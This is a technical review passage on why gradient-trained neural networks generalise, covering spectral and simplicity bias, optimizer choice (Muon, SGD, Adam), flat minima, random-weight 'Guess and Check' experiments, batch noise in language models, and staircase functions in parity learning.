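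Another measure of simplicity is frequency, or how rapidly a function goes up and down as its input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network with full-batch gradient descent to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from five to 50 cycles over the input range. The network learned the lower-frequency waves first, a tendency researchers call spectral bias.

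Rahaman and colleagues explain this partly by the size of the weights. A ReLU network needs large weights to produce rapid changes, and gradient descent increases them only gradually. Another explanation comes from very wide networks, where the matrix K stays constant. Removing 99% of an error takes 4.6 units of time along a direction where K has the eigenvalue 1, and 460 where the eigenvalue is 0.01. Belrose and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that these eigenvalues strongly favour simple functions in commonly used architectures. Such networks therefore learn simple functions first without encountering any saddles, and the loss falls smoothly.

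Learning slow changes first can protect a network from noise for a while. Rahaman and colleagues added waves of noise to the targets of a digit task. With high-frequency noise, the network's error on clean targets fell early in training, then rose as the network fitted the noise. Stopping training early would have avoided most of the damage. Low-frequency noise did more harm because the network learned it along with the digits.

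Other work measures simplicity by the statistics of the data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues summarize the main results in *Position* (2026). In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti and colleagues found that networks first use differences between the classes' average inputs, then relations between pairs of input values, and later relations among three or more. For example, if two pixels are always equal in one class and always opposite in the other, each pixel can have the same average in both classes, so the network has to use the relation between the pixels to tell the classes apart.

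Belrose and colleagues extended this to real data. They tested partly trained networks on artificial inputs that matched the real ones only in their simpler statistics. The loss on these inputs first fell, then rose as the networks came to depend on relations the artificial inputs lacked.

Language models show a similar order. According to Biderman and colleagues, Michaelov and others found in 2025 that a model's early predictions reflect how common each word is, soon afterwards which words tend to follow the previous one, and then which tend to follow the previous two. This held across model sizes and architectures. Developers usually train such models with Adam, so the order isn't unique to plain SGD.

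### Simple patterns or frequent ones

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that these results arise because gradient descent learns the most frequent patterns first, rather than the simplest, and the frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. This is essentially correct in the linear network. Each pattern needs only one hidden unit, so none is more complex than another, and strength alone determines the order in which the network learns them. The network's function becomes more complex only because the patterns accumulate.

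The sine-wave experiment is evidence that strength isn't the whole explanation. In one version, Rahaman and colleagues gave the slowest wave an amplitude of 0.1 and the fastest an amplitude of 1, with the others in between. The network still learned the slow waves first, even though the fast ones contributed more to the loss. But this was a small artificial task with one input, and it does little to explain why language models learn word frequencies before longer combinations.

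Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, also separated simplicity from usefulness, using data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each determined the class perfectly. Each image in one data set joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and either half was enough to identify the class.

After training, they randomized one kind of feature at a time, so that it was no longer related to the class. They scored the networks on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 means guessing. Randomizing the complex features left the score at 1.00, while randomizing the simple feature reduced it to about 0.5. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result, which shows that they had ignored the complex features entirely. The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive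 than the complex ones.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

If training continues for long enough, one might expect a network to learn the complex feature too. A small example shows why it may not. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let two inputs reveal it perfectly, x₁ = y and x₂ = y/2. The model predicts a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where each coefficient is again a product of two equal weights and starts at 0.001. With the remaining error e = 1 − a₁ − a₂/2, the coefficients change according to:

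da₁/dt = 2a₁e and da₂/dt = a₂e

The logarithm of a₁ grows twice as fast as that of a₂, so by the time a₁ has grown 984-fold, a₂ has grown only 31-fold. At that point a₁ ≈ 0.98 and a₂ ≈ 0.03 together leave no error, so the slopes are zero and training ends. If x₁ later disappears, the model outputs 0.016 when the right answer is 1. A complex feature is at the same disadvantage if its slopes start small. With classification losses the slopes never reach zero, but they become very small once the simple feature separates the classes.

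A one-layer model starting from zero would end with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and would output 0.2 without x₁. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but the two-layer model depends much more on the easier input.

Researchers call this problem shortcut learning when the easy feature predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Geirhos and others, which found that models often score well on familiar data by using such features. One of their examples is a 2019 study by McCoy and others, which tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and found that the models relied on superficial cues in the sentence structure. Such a model might accept that "the lawyer thanked the doctor" follows from "the doctor thanked the lawyer", because the words are the same.

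The training data affect which solution a model finds. Biderman and colleagues report that in 2024 Qin and others varied the complexity of the sentences in a language model's training data, and that this complexity determined whether the model learned their hierarchical structure or a shortcut based on word order.

### What happens when all directions get equal steps

Muon is an optimizer that changes the order of learning. Developers have adopted it because it trains networks faster, and DeepSeek used it for its language model DeepSeek-V4. Gradient descent changes a matrix of weights by different amounts in different directions. Near the start of the canary and salmon task, for example, the step for the shared pattern is three times as large as the one for the difference. Muon keeps the directions but makes the steps about the same size.

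*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed a simplified version that makes the steps exactly equal and leaves out momentum. In the linear network, w₁ and w₂ then grow at the same constant speed for every pattern. If they start near zero, a grows like t² and reaches s at t = √s. The network finishes learning the difference between canary and salmon at t = 1 and the shared pattern at t = 1.73.

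With simplified Muon, the network's output for the canary at t = 1 is about 0.67 for flying and −0.33 for swimming, but only 0.33 for moving. Gradient descent goes through a stage where the network has learned what the two animals have in common but hardly distinguishes them. Simplified Muon skips this stage. Dragutinović and colleagues also proved, under further assumptions, that simplified Muon trains all the heads of a linear attention layer at once, whereas gradient descent trains them one after another.

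They then tested whether the lost order affects the final solution. In one task, seven sources encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in different ways, and the network had to translate each code into the same four answers on seven output channels. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. The network trained by gradient descent on random batches gave the right answers for all 49. The network trained with simplified Muon learned the 14 equally well but failed on most of the others. Its shared layer used many more independent patterns than the four the task needs.

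In a second task, a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, although it had seen no examples of this step. When trained with the full version of Muon, it did poorly on −2. Dragutinović and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Liu and others that the language model GPT-2 memorized more with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

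Learning everything at once can also be an advantage. In a third experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel of varying brightness to images of handwritten digits, and its position indicated the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mostly on the shape of the digit, and at its best it recognized digits without the pixel better than Muon did. When the pixel was bright enough to be the strongest signal, SGD did worse than Muon, because SGD learns strong patterns first whether or not they are the right ones.

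In the translation task, both methods trained the same network on the same data to almost no error, but their solutions behaved differently on new combinations. At least part of the inductive bias therefore comes from the update rule. The update rule isn't the only source, since plain gradient descent also loses the order in a single-layer network or with large starting weights. The experiments were small, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train very large models stably with SGD, so the two methods can't yet be compared directly at that scale.

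The architecture may itself contribute a simplicity bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites work on untrained networks, in which random weights already tend to produce simple functions, and treats spectral bias as a separate effect of training. Comparing optimizers on a single architecture cannot show how much the architecture contributes.

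## Whether the optimizer or the architecture makes networks generalize, 2014 to 2026

To find out what the architecture contributes without the optimizer, researchers can draw random weights until a network fits the training data, then test it on new data. If such networks did as well as those trained with SGD, SGD would only have to find weights that fit the training data, because nearly any such weights would generalize equally well.

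For years, most researchers looked to SGD to explain why networks generalize. In 2014 Behnam Neyshabur and others reported that test error kept falling as they added hidden units to a network that could already fit all its training examples. Adding units creates more solutions that memorize the examples, so Neyshabur's group suspected that the training method was steering the network away from such solutions.

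### Maximum margin

In 2018 Daniel Soudry and others proved that gradient descent has such a preference in linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples, there are usually many boundaries that separate them. Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples, even though no term in the loss rewards a large margin (recounted in Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2021).

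The preference comes from the shape of the usual classification loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is an example's score and is positive if the classifier gets the example right. When m is large, the loss and its slope are both close to e^(−m), so they never reach zero and the weights keep growing. If the two examples nearest the boundary have scores of 10 and 12, the first has about seven times as much influence on the gradient as the second. Once the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 100 and 120, and the ratio is about 485 million. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect its direction, and each step moves the boundary away from them.

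Training may never get near this limit. If the earlier model a·x₁ + b·x₂ is trained on one example in which both inputs are 1 and the label is positive, the maximum-margin solution has equal weights. In a run from (5, −5) with the classification loss, the difference between the weights stays at 10, as it did with squared error, but the sum a + b grows without bound, so the ratio b/a approaches 1. Because the sum grows only logarithmically, with a learning rate of 0.1, b takes about 110,000 steps to become positive and about 10⁸³ steps to reach 90% of a.

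The proof doesn't rely on random batches, so this preference comes from following the slope of the loss. A different theory credits the noise.

### Flat minima and small batches

In 2016 Nitish Keskar and others reported that small batches lead SGD to flatter minima, and that the resulting networks do better on new data. In *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (2025), Louis puts the advantage at up to about 5% and adds that it can disappear if the learning rate is adjusted along with the batch size.

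The usual argument that flat minima generalize better is that the loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for training data. If their lowest points are 0.1 apart, a network at the training minimum has a loss on new data that is 0.005 above the minimum in a valley with curvature 1, but 0.5 above it in a valley with curvature 100.

Batch noise can drive SGD out of sharp minima because the curvature varies from batch to batch. Suppose half of the batches have curvature 30 at a minimum and the other half have curvature 0, so the average is 15. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step along the full gradient multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so full-batch descent converges. A batch step multiplies the distance by either 1 or −2, so SGD moves further away. At a flatter minimum, where the two curvatures are 10 and 0, the factors are 0 and 1, so SGD stays.

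Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, derived the general condition for a model with one parameter. If λ is the average curvature and Γ is its variance between batches, the fluctuations around the minimum stay bounded only if:

ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ)

For the sharper minimum above, the left side is 22.5 and the right side is 7.5. Theorists often approximate SGD noise as Brownian motion, which gives the weaker condition ηΓ < 2λ. The sharper minimum would pass this condition, since 22.5 is less than 30. Ignashin and colleagues also found that SGD never settles in nearly flat directions. The variance of the parameters along those directions grows in proportion to the number of steps, which they observed in both image and language models.

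Laurent Dinh and others objected to the flatness theory in 2017. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the curvatures at the second point add up to about 100 instead of 2. The same rescaling works in any ReLU network if one multiplies the weights into a unit by 10 and divides the weights out of it by 10. Any ReLU network that generalizes well can therefore be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes, so sharpness in this sense can't determine generalization. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, accept the point but reply that training methods which reduce ordinary sharpness still often improve generalization. Researchers have also proposed measures of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change, with mixed results.

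Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied when SGD settles into a minimum. They trained a network on MNIST digits in batches of 50 and saved its weights at intervals. They then continued training from each saved point with full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise and so descends into the valley the network is already in. Continuations from later points ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss. After a certain point in training, all continuations misclassified nearly the same test images, which suggests that SGD had stopped moving between valleys.

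Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination. Larger steps and smaller batches kept SGD moving between valleys for longer, and it ended in flatter ones, but test accuracy hardly changed. The experiment is good evidence that noise leads SGD to flat minima, but weak evidence that this improves generalization.

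A comparison of SGD with a very different optimizer has a similar limitation. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on 50,000 MNIST images, using either SGD with batches of 64 or a quasi-Newton method. The quasi-Newton method estimates the loss's curvature to choose its direction, searches for the best step size, and uses all the images at every step. It reached a much lower training loss than SGD. When Yu and Morozov stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two methods did about equally well on test images. When the quasi-Newton runs continued past that point, their test loss rose sharply in three of the four networks.

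In those three networks, the paths between quasi-Newton solutions also crossed higher barriers than the paths between SGD solutions, so the optimizer affected which minimum the networks reached. But the methods differ in their noise, use of curvature and step sizes, and we can't tell from this experiment which of these mattered. Since stopping early removed most of the difference in test loss, the quasi-Newton method may do worse mainly because it overfits the training data.

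### Why most settings that fit may already be simple

The rival view starts from the parameter-function map, which matches each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

A network with two ReLU units and one input x is small enough to count them. Each unit has an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, and adds v · max(ux, 0) to the output. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 settings. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1. Fourteen settings fit it:

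- Ten compute max(x, 0), which a single unit can do alone.
- Two compute the absolute value of x, which takes both units.
- Two compute x itself, which also takes both units.

The one-unit function is so common because it leaves the other unit five ways to contribute nothing. Picking at random among the settings that fit therefore gives the simplest function five times out of seven, without any optimizer. Large networks have far more of this redundancy. According to Mingard and colleagues, earlier work had found that the probability of a function under random weights falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. This resembles the 2⁻ⁿ weighting of programs in the theoretical ideal of global search, except that here the architecture itself produces the weighting.

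Mingard and colleagues tested whether SGD finds functions with the same probabilities as random sampling. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated this a million times with new starting weights. They described each trained network by the labels it gave to 100 test images. About 10³⁰ labellings are possible, and all of them are compatible with a perfect fit to the training data.

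Random sampling can't produce networks that fit 10,000 images, so the study used an approximation. A very wide network with random weights behaves almost like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that can be sampled directly for functions that fit the data. A million such samples had an average test error of 1.61%, compared with 1.88% for SGD. The 913 labellings that both methods produced accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The two methods' probabilities for a given labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

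They found similar agreement for convolutional networks on images of clothing, for a recurrent network on 45,000 film reviews, and when they trained with Adam and other variants of SGD. The agreement became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. They concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimizer makes only second-order corrections.

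The figure of 10³⁰ makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so one can predict the probability of a whole labelling from 100 separate error rates. Two methods that are about 98% accurate and tend to misclassify the same few badly written digits will therefore agree on most labellings. The Gaussian process is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, so the experiment compares SGD on a real network with random sampling on an idealized one.

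Louis separates the claim that the parameter-function map strongly favours simple functions from the claim that this preference, rather than the optimizer, is the main reason trained networks generalize. The first claim has better support, but it has exceptions. In deep networks with tanh units and large random weights, small changes in the input grow from layer to layer and the preference for simple functions fades. Mingard and others found in 2025 that such networks also generalize worse (cited in Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026), as one would expect if the preference matters. A preference for simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is simple. If the right answer in the two-unit network had been the absolute value of x, a randomly chosen setting that fit the data would have been wrong six times out of seven.

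Iain Johnston, Louis and others made a parallel argument about biology in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022). They proposed that many more genotypes encode simple, symmetrical structures than complicated ones. Random mutations therefore produce simple structures much more often, and selection can only choose among what mutations produce. Protein complexes, RNA structures and a model of gene regulation all showed the predicted bias. On this view, symmetry can be common even where it gives the organism no advantage, just as a network can compute a simple function although its loss doesn't reward simplicity.

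### Guess and Check

The most direct test is to draw random weights for a real network until they fit the training data. Chiang and others did this in 2023 and called the procedure Guess and Check. It is practical only for tiny data sets. Labeling images at random in two classes has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting 16 images right, and a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of getting 32 right.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) describes the original experiment, in which Chiang and others compared networks found by Guess and Check with networks trained by SGD that had a similar loss, after adjusting the loss for the size of the weights. The two groups of networks were about equally accurate on new images. This led to the volume hypothesis, that good solutions take up much more of the space of weights than bad ones, so any method that finds a fit will probably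 find a good one.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that Guess and Check generalizes if a narrow network could have produced the labels. Let p be the probability that a random draw computes exactly the right function. Guess and Check stops within about 1/p draws, because the right function always fits. A function that is wrong on a share ε of new inputs fits N random training examples with probability at most e^(−εN). Among 1/p draws, the expected number of functions that fit the examples but are wrong this often is therefore at most e^(−εN)/p, which is tiny once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

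We still have to show that p isn't too small. A wide network computes the same function as a narrow one if a few of its units copy the narrow network and all the others have outgoing weights of zero. The others' incoming weights can then take any values. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the narrow network has 5 hidden units, the wide one has 1,000, and each weight can take 256 values, including zero. Then only 1,500 of the wide network's 101,000 weights need specific values. For an error of 5%, about 166,000 examples are enough. If all the weights needed specific values, it would take 11 million.

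This explains how a network with far more weights than it needs can generalize without help from SGD. But the theorem doesn't establish how narrow a network can be and still label real photographs, or whether networks trained with SGD generalize even better.

Peleg and Hein found that SGD does perform better, and that a poor choice of starting weights had hidden this in the original experiment. Chiang and others had drawn each starting weight uniformly from −1 to 1. Such large weights produce large scores, so the classification loss is nearly flat once the network gets every training example right. Its slope is 0.27 at a score of 1, but two billionths at a score of 20. SGD therefore practically stopped at that point, with training examples still close to the decision boundary.

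Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fit the training images. With the original starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and Guess and Check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. When they trained networks found by Guess and Check further with SGD, nearly all of them improved, even though they already classified every training image correctly.

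Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. When trained with SGD, wider networks did better, and their decision boundaries lay further from the examples. Width made little difference with Guess and Check. Deeper networks did worse with Guess and Check, and the same or worse with SGD. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

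### Why width and depth have opposite effects

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that Guess and Check can get worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than chance. They studied matrix factorization, in which a learner reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements, representing the table as a product of weight matrices. In their experiments, the table was 5 by 5, every row was a multiple of the same row, and each of the 15 measurements was a weighted sum of the table's entries.

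In a very wide factorization with random weights, the entries of the table become independent random numbers. The measurements then give no information about anything unmeasured, so choosing weights that fit them doesn't help predict it. The theorem covers linear units and others, such as tanh, whose output changes only in sign when the input's sign is flipped. For normally distributed weights, the advantage of fitting the data over ignoring it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the network's width.

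The ReLU network with weights of −1, 0 and 1 shows a similar effect, although it falls outside the theorem. The table gives the share of settings whose output is 0 at the untested input x = −1:

| Hidden units | Among all settings | Among settings that fit the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 71% |
| 3 | 53% | 56% |

In a network with one unit, fitting the training example determines the output for the input −1. With three units, fitting the example has almost no effect on that output, because separate units can produce the outputs for 1 and −1.

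Gradient descent from small starting weights doesn't have this problem. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent reconstructs the table almost perfectly at any width, if the factorization has two linear layers and the measurements are suitable. This fits the order in which linear networks learn patterns, since training can stop before it adds any that aren't needed to fit the data. Alexander and colleagues therefore gave the first proof that gradient descent generalizes better than Guess and Check in some cases.

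Their result is consistent with the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, in which extra width does little harm. In that theorem, each additional unit adds one weight that has to be zero, so the number of examples required rises in proportion to the width. If the width keeps growing while the amount of data stays fixed, the guarantee eventually no longer holds.

Alexander and colleagues also proved that depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. If each layer stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the ratio is about 58 after ten layers. The product is then almost a table in which all rows are multiples of one row. Since the correct table has exactly this form, Guess and Check nearly always finds it once the network is deep enough. The proof requires linear units and rescales the random weights so that the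 product keeps a fixed size.

Depth adds its own bias, which helps when it matches the task. The correct table was as simple as a table can be, and deep random products tend to be simple in the same way. But in Peleg and Hein's experiments, deeper random networks were less likely to fit the images at all, which suggests that they computed functions poorly suited to the task.

### What happens with more data

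Pakman and colleagues noticed that experiments against the volume hypothesis had used at most 32 training images, while a 2026 study in its favour, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, had used much larger data sets. They suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, so they studied the range in between, using 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes.

Guess and Check would never finish with 600 images, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics. They restricted every weight to 1 or −1 to make the counting possible. The algorithm walks at random through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination but often rejects a move to a more common one. When the walk spends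 about equal time on all combinations, the estimates are correct up to a constant factor. The longest run took 645 hours.

The smallest of the three networks had 75,958 weights. The table below shows its test accuracies, and the third column gives the most common accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. Gradient training used full batches, with Adam and a method for training two-valued weights.

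| Data set | Training images | Random settings that fit | Gradient training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

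As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, the gap shrank by about half or more in every network, mostly before 300 images. From 300 to 600, the gap to full-batch training shrank in five of six cases, but the gap to training on random batches shrank in only three. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

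The conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage of gradient training. The gap in percentage points can shrink with more data simply because both methods approach 100% accuracy. If one compares error rates instead, random settings in the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient training with 30 MNIST training digits, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose in the other two networks. But on Fashion-MNIST it fell in all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 in the smallest.

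Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a fundamental explanation of generalization. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the new data, not just on the region of weights it lies in. They attribute the large volume of good solutions to the architecture's bias toward simple functions, on tasks where simple functions happen to be right.

The evidence on flat minima might also be explained by volume, because a flat minimum takes up more of the parameter space than a sharp one and is easier to hit by chance. But Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that the individual minima don't have to be large. Good solutions could also take up most of that space because there are very many small minima of similar quality.

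### Whether random batches matter

In the study by Pakman and colleagues, gradient-trained networks did better with full batches than with random ones in 16 of 18 comparisons, so batch noise was not the source of their advantage over random settings. Geiping and others had reached a similar conclusion for larger image networks in 2021. Peleg and Hein report that Geiping's group found full-batch gradient descent can perform about as well as SGD with explicit regularization added to the full-batch training.

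A calculation by Cattaneo and Shigida shows why explicit regularization might replace the noise. SGD with a momentum of 0.9 and a small learning rate η behaves on average like plain descent on a modified loss:

loss + 45η × (squared length of the full gradient) + 2.4η × (variance of the gradients of single examples)/b

Both extra terms favour flatter regions. The first is present even with full batches. The second comes from the noise and shrinks as the batch size b grows, so raising b from 50 to 5,000 reduces the term a hundredfold. Adding a similar penalty to the loss can produce the second term's effect without the noise.

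Batch noise may be useful only when a network sees the same examples many times. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared training that repeats examples with one-pass training, in which every batch contains new data. It did so for three networks: an 18-layer image network on 5 million synthetic pictures, a larger image network on ImageNet photographs, and the small version of GPT-2 on web text.

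When training repeated the data, large batches did better at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower test loss. In one-pass training, larger batches gave better results after any given number of steps, and small batches were useful only because each step took less computation.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether noise sends the network towards a different, slightly worse solution by switching some runs from small to large batches partway through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed almost the same curve as in a run that had used large batches from the start, apart from a shift in time. After the switch, the networks also computed functions similar to those from the run that had used large batches throughout. They therefore describe SGD in one-pass training as a noisy walk along the path that noiseless gradient descent would take. For a bowl-shaped loss with random noise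 added to the gradient, they prove that the average position of many SGD runs is exactly the position of gradient descent, and that more noise only raises the expected loss.

The ImageNet runs weren't strictly one-pass, since they went through the photographs ten times with random alterations. Weight decay, a form of regularization, still improved the results in one-pass training.

### Batch noise in language models

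Developers have often trained large language models with a single pass or less over their data, so the one-pass result applies to them. It suggests that batch noise isn't what makes these models generalize, though the noise does affect how fast they learn and which optimizer works best. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that SGD can compete with Adam on models the size of GPT-2 if the batches are small and the momentum and the limit on gradient size are carefully tuned. It attributes much of Adam's advantage at larger batch sizes to how gradient noise interacts with each optimizer.

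*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, 2026) found that the ranking of optimizers for language-model training changes with the batch size, even after extensive tuning. Much of the effect of batch size comes from very few directions. Making the batches 16 times larger partway through training opened a gap in the loss. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the steepest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of that gap over the next stretch of training, while keeping them in the same number of random directions barely helped. The best amount of noise can also change during a run, and *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why increasing the batch size during training helps.

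Flatness may still matter after a language model's initial training. Cattaneo and Shigida cite recent findings that sharper models lose more performance when their weights are stored with fewer digits, and forget more when trained further on other data. Two models with the same loss could differ in this respect, and Vyas and colleagues' comparisons of loss and predictions wouldn't reveal it.

Cattaneo and Shigida also found that the effect of batch noise on flatness depends on two settings of Adam, which control how many steps it averages past gradients and past squared gradients over. The common default is about 10 steps for gradients and 1,000 for squares. In theory and in small experiments, a large difference like this works better with small batches, and averages of similar length work better with large ones. Training on the same data more than once is also becoming more common, because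 good text is limited and developers often make several passes over the smaller data sets used in later stages of training. In those stages, the older results on small batches and flat minima could apply to language models after all.

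## How intermediate steps make hard functions learnable, 2021 to 2026

Two functions of the same four bits can differ enormously in how hard they are for SGD to learn. Suppose each input has d bits, all equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label depends on an unknown four of them, z₁ to z₄. One possible label is their parity, the product z₁z₂z₃z₄. Another is a sum that also contains shorter products:

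z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues called sums of this kind staircases in *The staircase property* (2021). They used SGD to train the same five-layer network on a ten-bit product and on the matching ten-step staircase, each with 30 input bits. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length, but learned nothing useful about the product alone.

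### How each term reveals the next

The slopes at the start of training explain why. For a hidden unit with a smooth response and small random weights, each product in the target contributes to the slope for each of its bits. That contribution is roughly proportional to the unit's weights on the product's other bits, multiplied together. For example, the slope for z₂ depends on the target multiplied by z₂, which turns z₁z₂ into z₁, and the unit responds to z₁ roughly in proportion to its weight on z₁.

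With 1,000 input bits, a typical starting weight is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. If the target is z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone, the slope for w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃w₄, which is about 0.00003. The same holds for the other three weights, so all four have to grow together from about 0.03. In the staircase, the term z₁ contributes to the slope for w₁ without this small factor, so w₁ grows at once. As w₁ rises from 0.03 to about 1, the contribution of z₁z₂ to the slope for w₂ becomes 30 times larger. Once w₂ has grown too, z₁z₂z₃ produces a much larger slope for w₃, and so on.

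Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a general measure of difficulty. They order a function's terms so that new bits appear as gradually as possible, and define the leap as the largest number of new bits that any term introduces. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the four-bit product has a leap of 4. In z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the terms introduce one, two and four new bits, so the leap is also 4.

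They conjecture that SGD with a new example at every step learns a function of leap k in about d^max(k−1, 1) steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000, that is about 10³ steps for the staircase and 10⁹ for the four-bit product. The second figure fits the statistical rule of thumb that detecting an average of size s in noise of size 1 takes about 1/s² examples, which is about a billion for s = 0.00003. A product of eight bits would take about 10²¹ steps, but adding the product of its first four bits to the target would reduce this to about 10⁹.

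In one experiment, the target function took 100 input bits and had four terms, which used one, five, nine and 14 of those bits. The network learned the terms one after another, with a plateau in the loss before each new one. Linear networks show similar plateaus, but here each plateau lasts until the network finds the next group of bits.

The proof of the conjecture covers only certain functions of normally distributed inputs and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. For functions of bits, the conjecture allows exceptions at special combinations of coefficients, because an earlier paper had proved that two-layer networks fail to learn some staircases in about d steps.

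The advantage of a staircase depends on learning features. A method with fixed features, such as the very wide networks whose hidden units hardly change, needs on the order of d⁴ examples and features for either of the four-bit functions, or 10¹² for 1,000 bits. But evolution should be able to use the same steps, because each step correlates with the labels and selection in Valiant's model measures correlations.

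Gradient descent probably needs a staircase that starts with short products. Abbe and colleagues describe staircases in which the short products are missing and the longest one contains all n bits. A learner using statistical queries can work down from that longest product, removing one bit at a time and testing at most n candidates at each stage. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent can't learn such functions if the network's architecture and starting weights treat all the units in a layer alike.

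### Progress that the accuracy doesn't show

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested SGD on a task with no intermediate steps, learning a parity of k bits hidden among n. They tried every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4, with several kinds of starting weights, batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, and 15 network designs ranging from a single unit with a wave-shaped response to networks with 1,000 hidden units. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Small transformers trained with Adam also succeeded, though only with batches of at least 16.

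In most designs, accuracy stayed close to 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. This looks like a blind search that eventually stumbles on the right bits, but several observations contradict that explanation:

- **No lucky runs.** If SGD were guessing among the 19,600 possible sets of three bits out of 50, one run in 20 would succeed within the first 1,000 guesses, although half of all runs would need more than 13,600. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none that finished much sooner than usual.
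- **The starting weights mattered more than the batches.** Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even with different random examples.
- **Extra width stopped helping.** More hidden units would speed up a blind search because each could make its own guesses. In practice, training time stopped improving beyond a certain width.
- **Time depended on k.** Random weights resemble the right solution with a probability that shrinks exponentially with n, whatever k is. Training time grew much more slowly with n, and at a rate that depended on k.

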